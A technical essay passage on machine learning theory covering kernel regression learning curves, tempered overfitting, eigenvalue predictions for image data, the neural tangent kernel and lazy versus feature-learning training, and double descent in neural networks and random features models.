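The derivation now needs an assumption, usually called universality, that replacing the eigenfunction values with independent Gaussian numbers does not change the error. Under this assumption, t_i is close to the trace of M₋ᵢ⁻¹. Leaving out one mode among many hardly changes that trace, so t_i has nearly the same value for every mode. If we call this value 1/κ, the share becomes λ_i/(λ_i + κ). The shares must add up to the trace of (M − nρI)M⁻¹, which is n − nρ/κ, and this equation determines κ. Simon and colleagues obtain the variances by differentiating the average fit with respect to the eigenvalues.

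Universality is false if taken literally. In the example kernel, the value of x determines the value of x², so the two features are not independent. The formula works to the extent that such dependence has little effect on sums over many modes and examples.

### A fixed budget

One part of the argument assumes only that the kernel table is invertible. Without a penalty, the recovered shares add up to exactly n for every training set and every complete set of orthogonal functions. With a penalty, the total is below n.

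For example, the first section's fit to the single point x = 1, y = 1 with features x and x² was 0.5x + 0.5x², which recovers half of the target whether the target is x or x². After the second feature was tripled, the shares became 0.1 for x and 0.9 for x². Both pairs of shares add up to 1, the number of examples. Simon and colleagues prove that, in general, raising one eigenvalue can only help the learning of its own mode and can only harm the learning of the others.

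No kernel therefore does well on every target, and some targets are hard for a whole family of kernels. One such family is the rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. Suppose the inputs are lists of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of all d entries. For odd d, Simon and colleagues show that the budget is shared among at least 2^(d−1) modes and that this target has the smallest share, at most n/2^(d−1). Its test error is then at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With d = 21, a rotation-invariant kernel needs more than 524,000 examples to reduce the error to a quarter of its starting value.

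As n grows, each mode receives a share of the new budget proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), so half-learned modes gain most. For a target in a mode with a low eigenvalue, the first few examples can even raise the test error. With no penalty, this happens if the target's eigenvalue is below Σλ_j²/(2Σλ_j). For one mode with eigenvalue 1 and ten with eigenvalue 0.1, the limit is 0.275, so a target in any of the ten weak modes is at first predicted worse than with no data, because the fit wrongly assigns its signal to the strong mode. Simon and colleagues confirmed this early rise in experiments. The rise is unrelated to an interpolation threshold and can occur for any spectrum.

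### Power-law eigenvalues and tempered overfitting

Kernel eigenvalues on real data often follow a power law, λ_i = i^(−α), with α above 1. Without a penalty and for large n, we can replace the sum in the equation for κ by an integral:

n = Σ 1/(1 + κi^α) ≈ C·κ^(−1/α), with C = (π/α)/sin(π/α).

So κ = (C/n)^α. With α = 2, κ is about 2.5/n². The n-th eigenvalue is 1/n², so the fit learns roughly the first n modes.

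The prefactor follows from a short calculation. Because the L_i sum to n, its denominator n − ΣL_i² equals ΣL_i(1 − L_i). Each term L_i(1 − L_i) equals −κ·dL_i/dκ, so the denominator is −κ times the derivative of C·κ^(−1/α), which is n/α. The prefactor is therefore

n/(n/α) = α.

As n grows, the fit captures every mode of the target, the bracketed term shrinks to σ², and the test error approaches ασ². The noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the excess risk however many examples there are.

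Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, call this tempered overfitting. They sort fitting methods by the limit of the test error as n grows:

- Benign: the limit is σ². This happens if nρ stays at a fixed positive value, or without a penalty if λ_i = 1/(i·ln^a i) with a above 1.
- Tempered: the limit is finite but above σ². Power laws without a penalty belong here, with the limit ασ².
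- Catastrophic: the error goes to infinity. This happens without a penalty if the eigenvalues decay at least as fast as i^(−ln i).

Near index i, the last spectrum behaves like a power law with exponent 2 ln i. This exponent grows without limit, and so does the noise amplification. Bartlett and colleagues had already identified the slow decay in the first case, and Mallinar and colleagues also determine how much the noise increases the test error under a power law.

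For common kernels, the effect of fitting noise exactly depends on the kernel's smoothness. The Laplace kernel, e^(−‖x−x′‖/w), has a sharp point at x = x′, and for d-dimensional data its eigenvalues decay with exponent α = 1 + 1/d. Fitting the noise then adds σ²/d to the test error, which is 10% of σ² in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x−x′‖²/(2w²)), is smooth and its eigenvalues decay faster than any power law, so fitting noise exactly with it is catastrophic.

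Mallinar and colleagues tested this on pure-noise responses with inputs on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel behaved as predicted both with and without a penalty, as did the Laplace kernel without one. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel without a penalty needed more examples before its error began to diverge. They also built exactly Gaussian features with exact power-law eigenvalues, and at n = 1,024 the test error was close to ασ² across a range of exponents.

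Their theorem concerns the limit of the error formula and assumes that the formula holds, which can fail in low dimensions. With d = 1 the Laplace kernel has α = 2, so the predicted excess is σ². But in this case the ridgeless fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbours, the noise contributes ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3. The overfitting is tempered, as predicted, but the predicted constant is 50% too high. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that universality does not quite hold in some noisy low-dimensional problems.

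*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) derives the eigenvalues instead of assuming them, for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs whose variance along the j-th principal direction is proportional to j^(−α). If α is above 1, the kernel eigenvalues decay with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. The variance of the ridgeless fit then levels off at a constant independent of n. With a fixed penalty (again without the 1/n), the variance goes to zero at an explicit rate.

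### How the error falls with n

To get a learning curve we also need the target's coefficients. Suppose v_i² = i^(−τ), with τ above 1 so that the target has a finite mean square. The modes that the fit has not learned are roughly those beyond the n-th, and their squared coefficients add up to about n^(1−τ)/(τ − 1). The modes before the n-th are not perfectly learned either. In the first few, 1 − L_i is about κ/λ_i, so each leaves an error proportional to κ², or n^(−2α). The slower of the two rates wins. Without noise or penalty, the excess risk falls as

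n^(−m), where m is the smaller of τ − 1 and 2α.

A target concentrated in the leading modes (large τ) is learned faster, but only up to the exponent 2α.

With noise and no penalty, the excess risk stops falling at (α − 1)σ². A penalty lets us choose a larger κ, so that the fit learns only about k = κ^(−1/α) modes. The unlearned signal then adds a term of order k^(−m) to the excess risk, and the noise adds about σ²k/n. The k that minimizes their sum grows as n^(1/(m+1)), and the excess risk then falls as n^(−m/(m+1)).

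The table gives the formula's values for α = 2 and τ = 2, so m = 1. The mean square of the target is 1.64.

| n | No noise, no penalty | σ² = 0.01, no penalty | σ² = 0.01, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0102 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 |

With 100 examples, the penalty hardly matters because most of the error is unlearned signal. With 100,000 examples, the penalty reduces the excess risk by a factor of 20. In the last column, ten times more data eventually reduces the error by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), compared with a factor of 10 when there is no noise.

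If the penalty ρ is held fixed instead, more data eventually stops helping because the effective ridge can never fall below ρ, so modes with eigenvalues far below ρ stay unlearned. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, with training time corresponding to 1/ρ. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, describe how the modes are learned during training when the eigenvalues follow a power law. Modes with large eigenvalues are learned first. When the training is noisy, the test error falls to a minimum and then rises as fluctuations build up in the coefficients. Their theory relates the best stopping time to the exponent of the power law.

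### From physics to proofs

Peter Sollich derived the error formula in 2001, in work on Gaussian process regression, a probabilistic version of kernel regression. It attracted wide attention only after researchers connected kernels to very wide neural networks. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan rederived it in 2020 by approximating the learning curve with a differential equation, and again in 2021 with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging over random data. Jacot and co-authors used random matrix theory in 2020 and also found a way to estimate the test error from the training data alone. Loureiro and co-authors extended the approach to other convex losses in 2021. Simon and colleagues contributed the budget argument, which replaces most of these techniques with linear algebra.

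Statisticians had meanwhile proved equivalent formulas for linear regression. Simon and colleagues observe that physicists and statisticians worked on virtually the same problem while largely unaware of each other. The physicists assumed universality and checked it by experiment, while the statisticians made an equivalent assumption in their theorems by requiring inputs with suitably well-behaved components.

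The replica calculation does not guarantee that the formula is accurate for a particular n. Jacot and co-authors proved error bounds, but these become infinite as the penalty goes to zero, the case of most interest for double descent. Later proofs use deterministic equivalents, which are non-random values that bias and variance stay close to. According to Rizzi and colleagues, these proofs now give versions of the formula that hold at finite n and do not depend on the dimension. They credit Cheng and Montanari with the result for ridge regression, Misiakiewicz and Saeed with the one for kernel regression, and Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz with the one for random features. The theorems still place conditions on the features, and nobody has proved that a set of photographs meets them.

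### Predictions for image data

The formula nevertheless predicts test error well on images, as in the digit test by Misiakiewicz and Saeed. Simon and colleagues also compared predicted and measured errors for pairs of classes from MNIST, a standard set of digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from about 10,000 training images, averaged over 15 trials, and reported good agreement throughout. The CIFAR-10 eigenvalues roughly followed a power law with exponent 1, and those of MNIST decayed slightly faster.

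Finding the eigenvalues for these predictions requires building the table of kernel values for a large labelled sample and decomposing it, which takes about as much computation as the regression itself. The estimates are also unreliable for the smallest eigenvalues. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) decomposed a table for 25,000 images and found that the predicted curve became less accurate as the training set approached that size. Numerical decomposition also does not identify the eigenfunctions.

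### Eigenvalues from the data covariance

Karkada and colleagues replace the decomposition with an explicit guess. Let θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let z₁, z₂, … be the coordinates along those directions, each rescaled to variance 1. For a rotation-invariant kernel, they propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero under a normal distribution.

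On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, the kernel can be expanded as Σ (c_m/m!)(x·x′)^m. The proposed eigenvalue of a polynomial of total degree m is also a product, c_m times one factor of θ_j for each power of z_j. For example, the eigenvalue of z₁z₂ is c₂θ₁θ₂.

For the Gaussian kernel, each extra degree divides c_m by w². If w² = 10, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.05, the eigenvalues relative to that of the constant function are 0.1 for z₁, 0.01 for z₁² − 1, 0.005 for z₂ and 0.0005 for z₁z₂. As n grows and κ falls, the model therefore learns a quadratic function of the strong direction (z₁² − 1) before a linear function of the weak one (z₂).

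The reason is easiest to see in one dimension with a wide kernel, whose features are close to 1, x, x² and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The largest direction of variation is the constant, and the next is x. The third comes from x², which overlaps with the constant. When x has variance 1, removing the overlap leaves a multiple of x² − 1. Continuing this way produces the Hermite polynomials.

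Karkada and colleagues prove two versions of the claim for Gaussian inputs, one for the Gaussian kernel as its width goes to infinity, and one for kernels that depend only on x·x′, as the ratio of each c_m to the previous one goes to zero. Rizzi and colleagues have since proved that the eigenvalue formula becomes exact for polynomial kernels without requiring these ratios to go to zero, if the inputs are Gaussian and their effective dimension, (Σθ_j)²/Σθ_j², goes to infinity.

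Images are not Gaussian, so whether the guess works for them is an empirical question. Karkada and colleagues tested it on three collections:

- CIFAR-5m, more than five million artificial images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10
- SVHN, more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits
- ImageNet-32, photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

Some targets were single polynomials and others were real labels, such as vehicles against animals or odd digits against even ones. The target's coefficients were estimated from 80,000 labelled images, using 30,000 polynomials whose overlaps were removed one at a time. The predicted learning curves closely follow the measured ones, which are averages over up to 50 trials. On ImageNet-32 with a Laplace kernel, the method also predicts the number of examples needed to halve the initial error on a polynomial target, including the constant factor. A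 calculation that treats all directions as equally variable gets the curves badly wrong.

I would not take the title's "only raw data statistics" quite literally, because for real labels the method needs a large labelled sample to describe the target. Karkada and colleagues note that describing the target completely would be as hard as solving the learning problem. Still, the method can use one set of coefficients for every rotation-invariant kernel, whereas a numerical decomposition has to be repeated for each.

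With the Laplace kernel, Karkada and colleagues first scaled every image to the same length and partly evened out the variances. Without the scaling, the prediction failed on the real SVHN labels. The Laplace kernel's expansion coefficients eventually grow so quickly that the series has to stop at a degree between about 5 and 10.

They also found three conditions that break the approximation. The kernel can be too narrow compared with the spread of the data. For kernels with a sharp point, such as the Laplace kernel, the effective dimension can be too low, though about 20 is usually enough. The data can also be too far from Gaussian. Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst for a table of mushroom characteristics. The method works better on complex images than on simple ones, apparently because each principal coordinate of a complex image mixes many influences and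 so has a distribution closer to Gaussian.

### The same order in networks that learn features

In a kernel method, the eigenvalues set the order in which the model learns polynomials as n grows. Karkada and colleagues tested whether a neural network whose features change learns them in the same order during training. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, each on a single polynomial target, with fresh examples at every step, and counted the steps until the error fell below 0.1. The inputs were either 200-dimensional Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images. In separate runs on ten-dimensional Gaussian data, the first layer's weights grew mainly along the directions that the target used, which confirmed that such networks were learning features.

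The predicted eigenvalue λ ranked the polynomials well, but the training time grew as λ^(−1/2), whereas gradient descent on a fixed kernel takes a time proportional to 1/λ. A target with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times. The exponent of 1/2 stayed the same when the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and data covariance were changed. It rose to 1 when Karkada and colleagues rescaled the network's output so that its features hardly changed, and fell to about 0.4 when they pushed the network further towards feature learning.

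These experiments measure training time for one polynomial at a time, with unlimited examples. They do not give the test error of a network trained on n examples. Computing that error as a sum over modes would require learnabilities that no longer come from a fixed kernel.

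## When does a neural network behave like a kernel method?

A smooth model is almost linear in its weights near their initial values. If training can fit the data without moving the weights far, the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features, and the error formula for kernels applies. How far the weights must move depends mainly on the scale of the network's output. The number of neurons matters only through its effect on that scale.

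### The linearised network

Let W be the list of all the weights in a network and W₀ their starting values. To first order in the change of the weights,

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x)·(W − W₀),

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at W₀. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in W, though usually not in x. Minimising its squared error is therefore linear regression with features ∇f(x), coefficients W − W₀ and responses y_i − f(x_i; W₀). The corresponding kernel is

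K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it under that name, usually shortened to NTK.

The coefficients W − W₀ start at zero, so gradient descent with small steps reaches the minimum-norm fit, which is ridgeless kernel regression with the NTK. The linearised network's prediction is then

f(x; W₀) + k(x)ᵀM⁻¹(y − f₀),

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, M is the table of kernel values among the training inputs, and f₀ lists the starting outputs. The random starting function therefore affects the predictions away from the training inputs. In very wide networks its effect averages to zero over many random starts, and one can remove it altogether by subtracting the starting network from the output.

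*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also solves for the whole course of training. The training error along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A wide network is close to its linearisation for other losses too, but only squared loss gives this closed form.

### A network with two weights

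The smallest useful example has one input and two weights:

f(x) = s(uv − 1)x.

The constant s is the output scale. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The single training example is x = 1, y = 1. The output's derivatives with respect to u and v are svx and sux, so the kernel is s²(u² + v²)x·x′.

The two weights stay equal by symmetry, and training ends when uv = 1 + 1/s. By then the kernel has grown by the same factor, 1 + 1/s. For s = 100, the kernel grows by 1% and each weight moves from 1 to 1.00499, compared with 1.005 in the linearised network. For s = 0.1, the kernel grows elevenfold and each weight ends at 3.32, compared with 6 in the linearised network. With weights of 6, the real network would output 3.5 instead of 1.

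Both versions of this network nevertheless learn the same function, f(x) = x, because there is only one feature to use. A second input makes the difference visible. Let

f(x) = s(u₁v₁ − 1)x₁ + s(u₂v₂ − 1)x₂,

again with all weights starting at 1, and take the training point from the first section, with input (1, 2) and response 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the kernel's x₁ part grows by a factor q and its x₂ part by q², where 2q² + q = 3 + 1/s.

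| Output scale s | Growth of the x₁ part | Growth of the x₂ part | Fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.002 | 1.004 | (0.200, 0.400) |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.41 | (0.186, 0.407) |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 5.34 | (0.131, 0.434) |
| 0.001 | 22.1 | 490 | (0.021, 0.489) |

The top row is the minimum-norm fit, (1/5, 2/5). As s falls, the fit approaches (0, 1/2), the smallest-sum fit that Zhao's squared coefficients also approached. The network's weights and data are the same in every row, so the output scale alone determines which function it learns. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes a similar result by Woodworth and co-authors, in which a large starting scale leads to the smallest sum of squares and a small one to the smallest sum of absolute values.

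### The lazy-training argument

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that the same thing happens in almost any smooth model. They compare two effects of a small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivatives. If the loss falls much faster than the derivatives change, the model can fit the data while its kernel stays nearly constant. They call this lazy training. For squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

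(starting error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is much smaller than 1. In the two-weight network with one input, the starting error is 1, the second derivatives have size s and the first derivatives have size s√2. The ratio is therefore 1/(2s), which is 0.005 for s = 100 and 5 for s = 0.1.

Multiplying any model's output by s multiplies both kinds of derivative by s, so the ratio falls as 1/s as long as the starting error does not grow. The −1 in the example keeps the starting error from growing. Without it, the output would start at s, so the starting error would grow with s and the ratio would level off at 1/2.

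Chizat and colleagues prove that if the starting output is zero, then over any fixed training time, both the change in the weights and the difference between the outputs of the real and linearised models are at most of order 1/s. (They divide the loss by s² so that training takes a comparable time at every scale.) For models with enough weights to fit every example, they prove bounds that hold throughout training. These theorems also apply to models other than neural networks.

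The opposite of lazy training is rich training, in which the hidden representation changes. In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another with three hidden neurons. The trained network's neurons turned towards the target's three directions when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when the weights were large, although the training error still fell almost to zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the contrast with 200 neurons by changing only the output multiplier, from 0.1 for rich training to 30 for lazy training.

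### Why very wide networks can be lazy

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_j g(w_j·x),

whose weights all start as independent random numbers of order 1, with mean zero. A sum of N such random terms has a typical size of √N, so dividing by √N keeps the starting output at order 1 however wide the network is.

One gradient step on an example with error e changes the inner weights w_j by an amount proportional to e·a_j·g′(w_j·x)·x/√N, so each hidden neuron's output changes by about 1/√N. Multiplying this change by a_j/√N gives the neuron's contribution to the change in the network's output, which is of order 1/N. Each contribution contains the factor a_j², so every neuron moves the output in the direction that reduces the error, and the N contributions add up to a change of order 1. With 10,000 neurons, each hidden output changes by about 0.01 and contributes about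 0.0001, for a total of about 1. If the contributions had random signs, they would add up to only about 0.01.

The NTK of this network is

(1/N) Σ g(w_j·x)g(w_j·x′) + (x·x′)(1/N) Σ a_j²g′(w_j·x)g′(w_j·x′).

The first sum comes from the outer weights and is the kernel of the random features model. The second comes from the inner weights. Both are averages over N neurons, so as N grows they approach fixed values and the change from training goes to zero. A lazy network differs from a random features model, even though neither changes its hidden representation, because training the inner weights adds the second sum to the kernel. This changes which functions the network can fit easily.

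Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel also becomes constant in deep networks, for a fixed training set and training time. They call the vanishing change in the hidden neurons "somewhat counterintuitive", since people generally assume hidden layers learn good representations.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues measured how much the weights and the kernel change during training. They trained networks with three hidden layers of width N on 128 images of digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√N for the first and last layers and as 1/N between hidden layers. The kernel's relative change fell roughly as 1/N, faster than the proven bound of 1/√N. Their theorem also requires a learning rate below a threshold. Yang and Hu cite a toy model in which a large learning rate takes a wide network out of the kernel regime, after a time that grows at least as fast as the logarithm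 of the width.

### The infinite-width limit that learns features

Mean-field scaling divides the output by N instead of √N and multiplies the learning rate by N to compensate. Each inner weight then moves by an amount of order 1, because the factor N in the learning rate cancels the 1/N in the derivative. The hidden representation therefore changes however wide the network is. The output also changes by an amount of order 1, since its change is the average of N changes of that size. The scaling is called mean-field because, in the infinite-width limit, one can follow the distribution of all the neurons instead of each neuron separately.

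Both scalings fit the formula f(x) = (s/N) Σ a_j g(w_j·x). Mean-field scaling keeps s at 1, while dividing the sum by √N sets s = √N, so widening a network under the second scaling also increases its output scale. At N = 10,000, s is 100, the value at which the kernel in the two-weight example grew by 1%. Similarly, Chizat and colleagues' bound on the laziness ratio falls as 1/√N when the output is a sum divided by √N, but not when it is a sum divided by N.

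In deep networks, the adjustments differ by layer. Yang and Hu derive them in their maximal update parameterisation. The output weights start smaller than in standard practice by a factor of √N. For ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate is proportional to N in the first layer, independent of N in the middle layers and proportional to 1/N in the last. Every layer then changes as much as it can while the outputs stay bounded as N grows.

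They also prove a theorem about a family of such scalings for fully connected networks. If the outputs stay finite as N grows but training still changes them, the limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes particular smooth nonlinearities and a training time that does not grow with N. It fails without the nonlinearity, because training only the first layer of a linear network changes its hidden representation but leaves the kernel fixed.

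Networks are usually started with random weights of variance 1/N, where N is the width, and this leads to the kernel limit as N grows. Yang and Hu stress that this result describes only the limit, so a finite network may still learn features. In the kernel limit, training on one task cannot produce hidden features that help with another, which is hard to reconcile with practice. In 2020 they computed the kernel limit and a feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into groups in the feature-learning limit. In 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues described it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

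### Measuring feature learning

The most direct measurement compares each hidden neuron's output on the same input before and after training. This has a weakness, because the neurons could all change while the information they carry stays the same, for example if training merely rotated the representation. Yang and Hu therefore also track the feature kernel,

(1/N) Σ h_j(x)h_j(x′),

where h_j(x) is the output of neuron j in the last hidden layer. A rotation leaves this kernel unchanged, and so does not affect a new output layer trained on the same features with a ridge penalty. They prove that, in their family of infinite-width limits, the neurons' outputs change if and only if the feature kernel does. Other researchers measure the change in the NTK, as Lee and colleagues did. Chizat and colleagues also count how many neurons respond to the same inputs before and after training.

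A change in the kernel is not enough to show that the network has learned anything useful. In the one-input example with s = 0.1, the kernel grew elevenfold without affecting the learned function. With two inputs, the kernel changed in shape as well as size, and the learned function changed with it. To establish that features have adapted to a task, one has to examine the final kernel as well as how much it changed.

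Simon, Kunin and colleagues describe the definition of feature learning as much debated, but everyone agrees that it at least requires hidden activations to change from their starting values. Researchers who study how trained networks work internally usually mean something more specific by a feature, such as a direction in the hidden activations that represents a recognisable property of the input. That notion does not yet have a generally accepted mathematical definition. The distinction between lazy and rich training is more precise, but it does not identify what a network has learned.

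### Near-linear fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a new task. The infinite-width theorems of Jacot and colleagues require random initial weights, so they do not apply here, but one can still calculate the NTK at the pretrained weights. This kernel's features include whatever the network learned during pretraining.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method on 14 language tasks with small training sets. They required each training step to change the model's output by the amount that the derivatives predict, and the derivatives to stay close to their starting values. Kernel regression did well only when they posed the task as filling in a blank. To classify a film review as positive or negative, for example, one can add a phrase such as "It was" followed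 by a blank, and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". In those cases, the kernel often described the course of fine-tuning too. Kernel regression did not do well when they instead attached a new output layer to the model.

Their explanation is that a suitable prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, in which these models learned to fill in missing words. The pretrained model already does fairly well, so the starting error in Chizat and colleagues' ratio is small and fine-tuning has little to correct. The proof assumes that this error would vanish in an infinitely wide pretrained model. That assumption cannot hold for a task that needs a new, randomly initialized output layer.

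Whether a network behaves like a kernel method also depends on the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel for Adam's early steps, which replaces one of the two lists of derivatives with the signs of its entries. They also cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when the batches are large.

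Later work has extended the approach to larger models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses fine-tuning as regression with a constant NTK, and notes that earlier work with linearised models had not measured how closely fine-tuning follows them. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) tests LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, for lazy behaviour. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the linear approximation to design a more efficient fine-tuning method, and cites experimental support for the approximation in pretrained language models.

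These findings do not imply that pretraining was lazy, because lazy pretraining would not have produced features worth reusing. The explanation based on small starting errors also gives no reason to expect linear behaviour when a model is fine-tuned on a task it initially does badly.

### Do kernel models explain why networks generalise?

The lack of feature learning in the NTK limit led to a dispute in 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argued that neither the NTK nor the related Gaussian process model could account for the success of neural networks. In the Gaussian process model, one draws wide networks at random and keeps those that fit the data. Their average prediction is again kernel regression, but with the random features kernel. The post argued that in both models, a neuron that detects cars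 would have to exist before training, which is very unlikely.

One commenter accepted the mathematics but not this interpretation. They argued that features might be combinations of many neurons, and that a combination can change substantially even if each neuron barely moves, as the output does. The post's author replied that almost all other combinations stay fixed and that the NTK does not change regardless. Earlier training can therefore help with a new task only by changing the function from which the regression starts. If two tasks both involve eyes, this helps only if eyes are related to the response in the same way in both. If the relation has the opposite sign, the earlier training does harm. The commenter moved moderately towards the author's view after hearing of experiments in which networks outperformed their own NTKs, with a larger gap on harder tasks.

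Another objection was that a theory can predict how well networks generalise without describing their neurons. Networks may do better than the NTK because they have a slightly better prior (a built-in preference among the functions that fit the data), in which case the advantage would not be evidence for feature learning. The reply was that any such prior would probably have to account for feature learning, at least implicitly. Features learned in pretraining help with later tasks, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were useless for the task they were learned on.

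The objection is right that a gap in accuracy does not by itself identify its cause, but the type of the better prior matters. If it is another Gaussian process, it amounts to another fixed kernel, and the fixed budget from the previous section still limits what it can learn. A non-Gaussian prior can avoid this limit, and its predictions can adapt to the data much as learned features do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues describe a line of research on such priors that starts from the Gaussian process and adds the effects of finite width.

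One can tell the two cases apart from the network's predictions. With a fixed kernel and a starting output of zero, predictions are linear in the training responses, so doubling every response doubles every prediction. This does not hold for the two-input network with s = 0.1. A response of 1 gives the coefficients (0.131, 0.434), but a response of 2 gives (0.215, 0.892) instead of (0.262, 0.869). No Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and mean zero can reproduce this behaviour.

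## Do these curves explain double descent in neural networks?

In linear regression, the error peaks where the number of fitted coefficients equals the number of examples. A fully trained network has no such simple count, because its features change along with its output weights. Experiments have still found peaks in trained networks. The random features model is the best available link between those peaks and the linear theory, because it has the form of a small neural network and researchers can calculate its error exactly.

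### The founding experiments

In the 2019 paper that named double descent, Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer, using 4,000 images of digits. Each network had ten outputs, one for each digit. An exact fit has to satisfy 4,000 × 10 conditions, which suggests a threshold at 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden neurons. The threshold appeared there, and test error improved beyond it. Small networks easily get stuck at a poor fit, so below the threshold Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. The results varied more with fresh random weights, but the double descent was still clear.

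In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested the larger architectures of the time. They varied the width of ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier), a five-layer convolutional network, and transformers for translation. In some runs they also replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNet's error levelled off near the threshold, but with 5% or more wrong labels it rose to a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the error peaked even with correct labels, as it did for the transformers. With correct labels and unmodified CIFAR-10 images, the five-layer network's error peaked when it was trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent.

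Nakkiran and colleagues found similar behaviour when they varied two other quantities:

- Training time. With 20% wrong labels, a wide ResNet's test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. No network they tested in this way with correct labels did this.
- Sample size. For some transformer sizes, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made the test loss worse. This is the counterpart of what Nakkiran found in linear regression.

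"Deep Double Descent" uses one quantity to describe double descent in model size, training time and sample size. This quantity, the effective model complexity of a training procedure, is the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no training error. The paper proposes that test error behaves unusually when this number is close to n, the number of training examples. For random features it equals N, the number of neurons. Longer training raises it, while wrong labels lower it and so move the peak towards larger models. Stopping training early usually removes the peak, as expected if the network never reaches zero training error, but ResNets on CIFAR-100 kept a peak even with the best stopping time.

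The proposal is useful but informal. Finding a network's effective complexity requires training it, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the cut-off for "almost no training error" (10%) by rule of thumb. They also had no theory of how wide the critical region is. Their definition therefore helps to locate a peak but not to predict its height.

Later experiments support the main pattern. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) again found that wrong labels strengthen the peak and shift it to larger models, and that some networks have no peak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and argues that the same explanation applies to both.

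### Nonlinear features as linear features plus noise

In plain linear regression, adding a coefficient also adds an input variable. A random features model has the form Σ a_j g(w_j·x), with only the a_j trained. Its width N, the sample size n and the input dimension d can all vary independently.

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error as the number of samples, the input dimension and the number of random features go to infinity at fixed ratios. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere, and the target is a linear function, optionally with a random nonlinear function added.

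The calculation has a surprisingly simple interpretation. Scale the weights so that w_j·x has variance 1, and call its value z. Any reasonable nonlinearity then splits into three parts:

g(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + remainder.

Here μ₀ is the average of g(z) and μ₁ is the average of z·g(z), both for a standard normal z. The remainder averages to zero and is uncorrelated with z. Its variance, μ*², is the average of g(z)² minus μ₀² and μ₁². For the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, μ₀ is 0.40, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ*² is 0.091.

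Mei and Montanari show that the limiting test error is the same in a model with Gaussian features, where each neuron outputs μ₀ + μ₁w_j·x plus independent noise of variance μ*². This is called Gaussian equivalence. The noise can stand in for each neuron's nonlinear remainder because the remainders of different neurons are almost uncorrelated. Two random unit weight vectors have an inner product of about 1/√d, and the correlation between their neurons' remainders is of order its square, 1/d. At d = 1,000 these are about 0.03 and 0.001. When N and n grow only in proportion to d, correlations this weak do not affect the limit.

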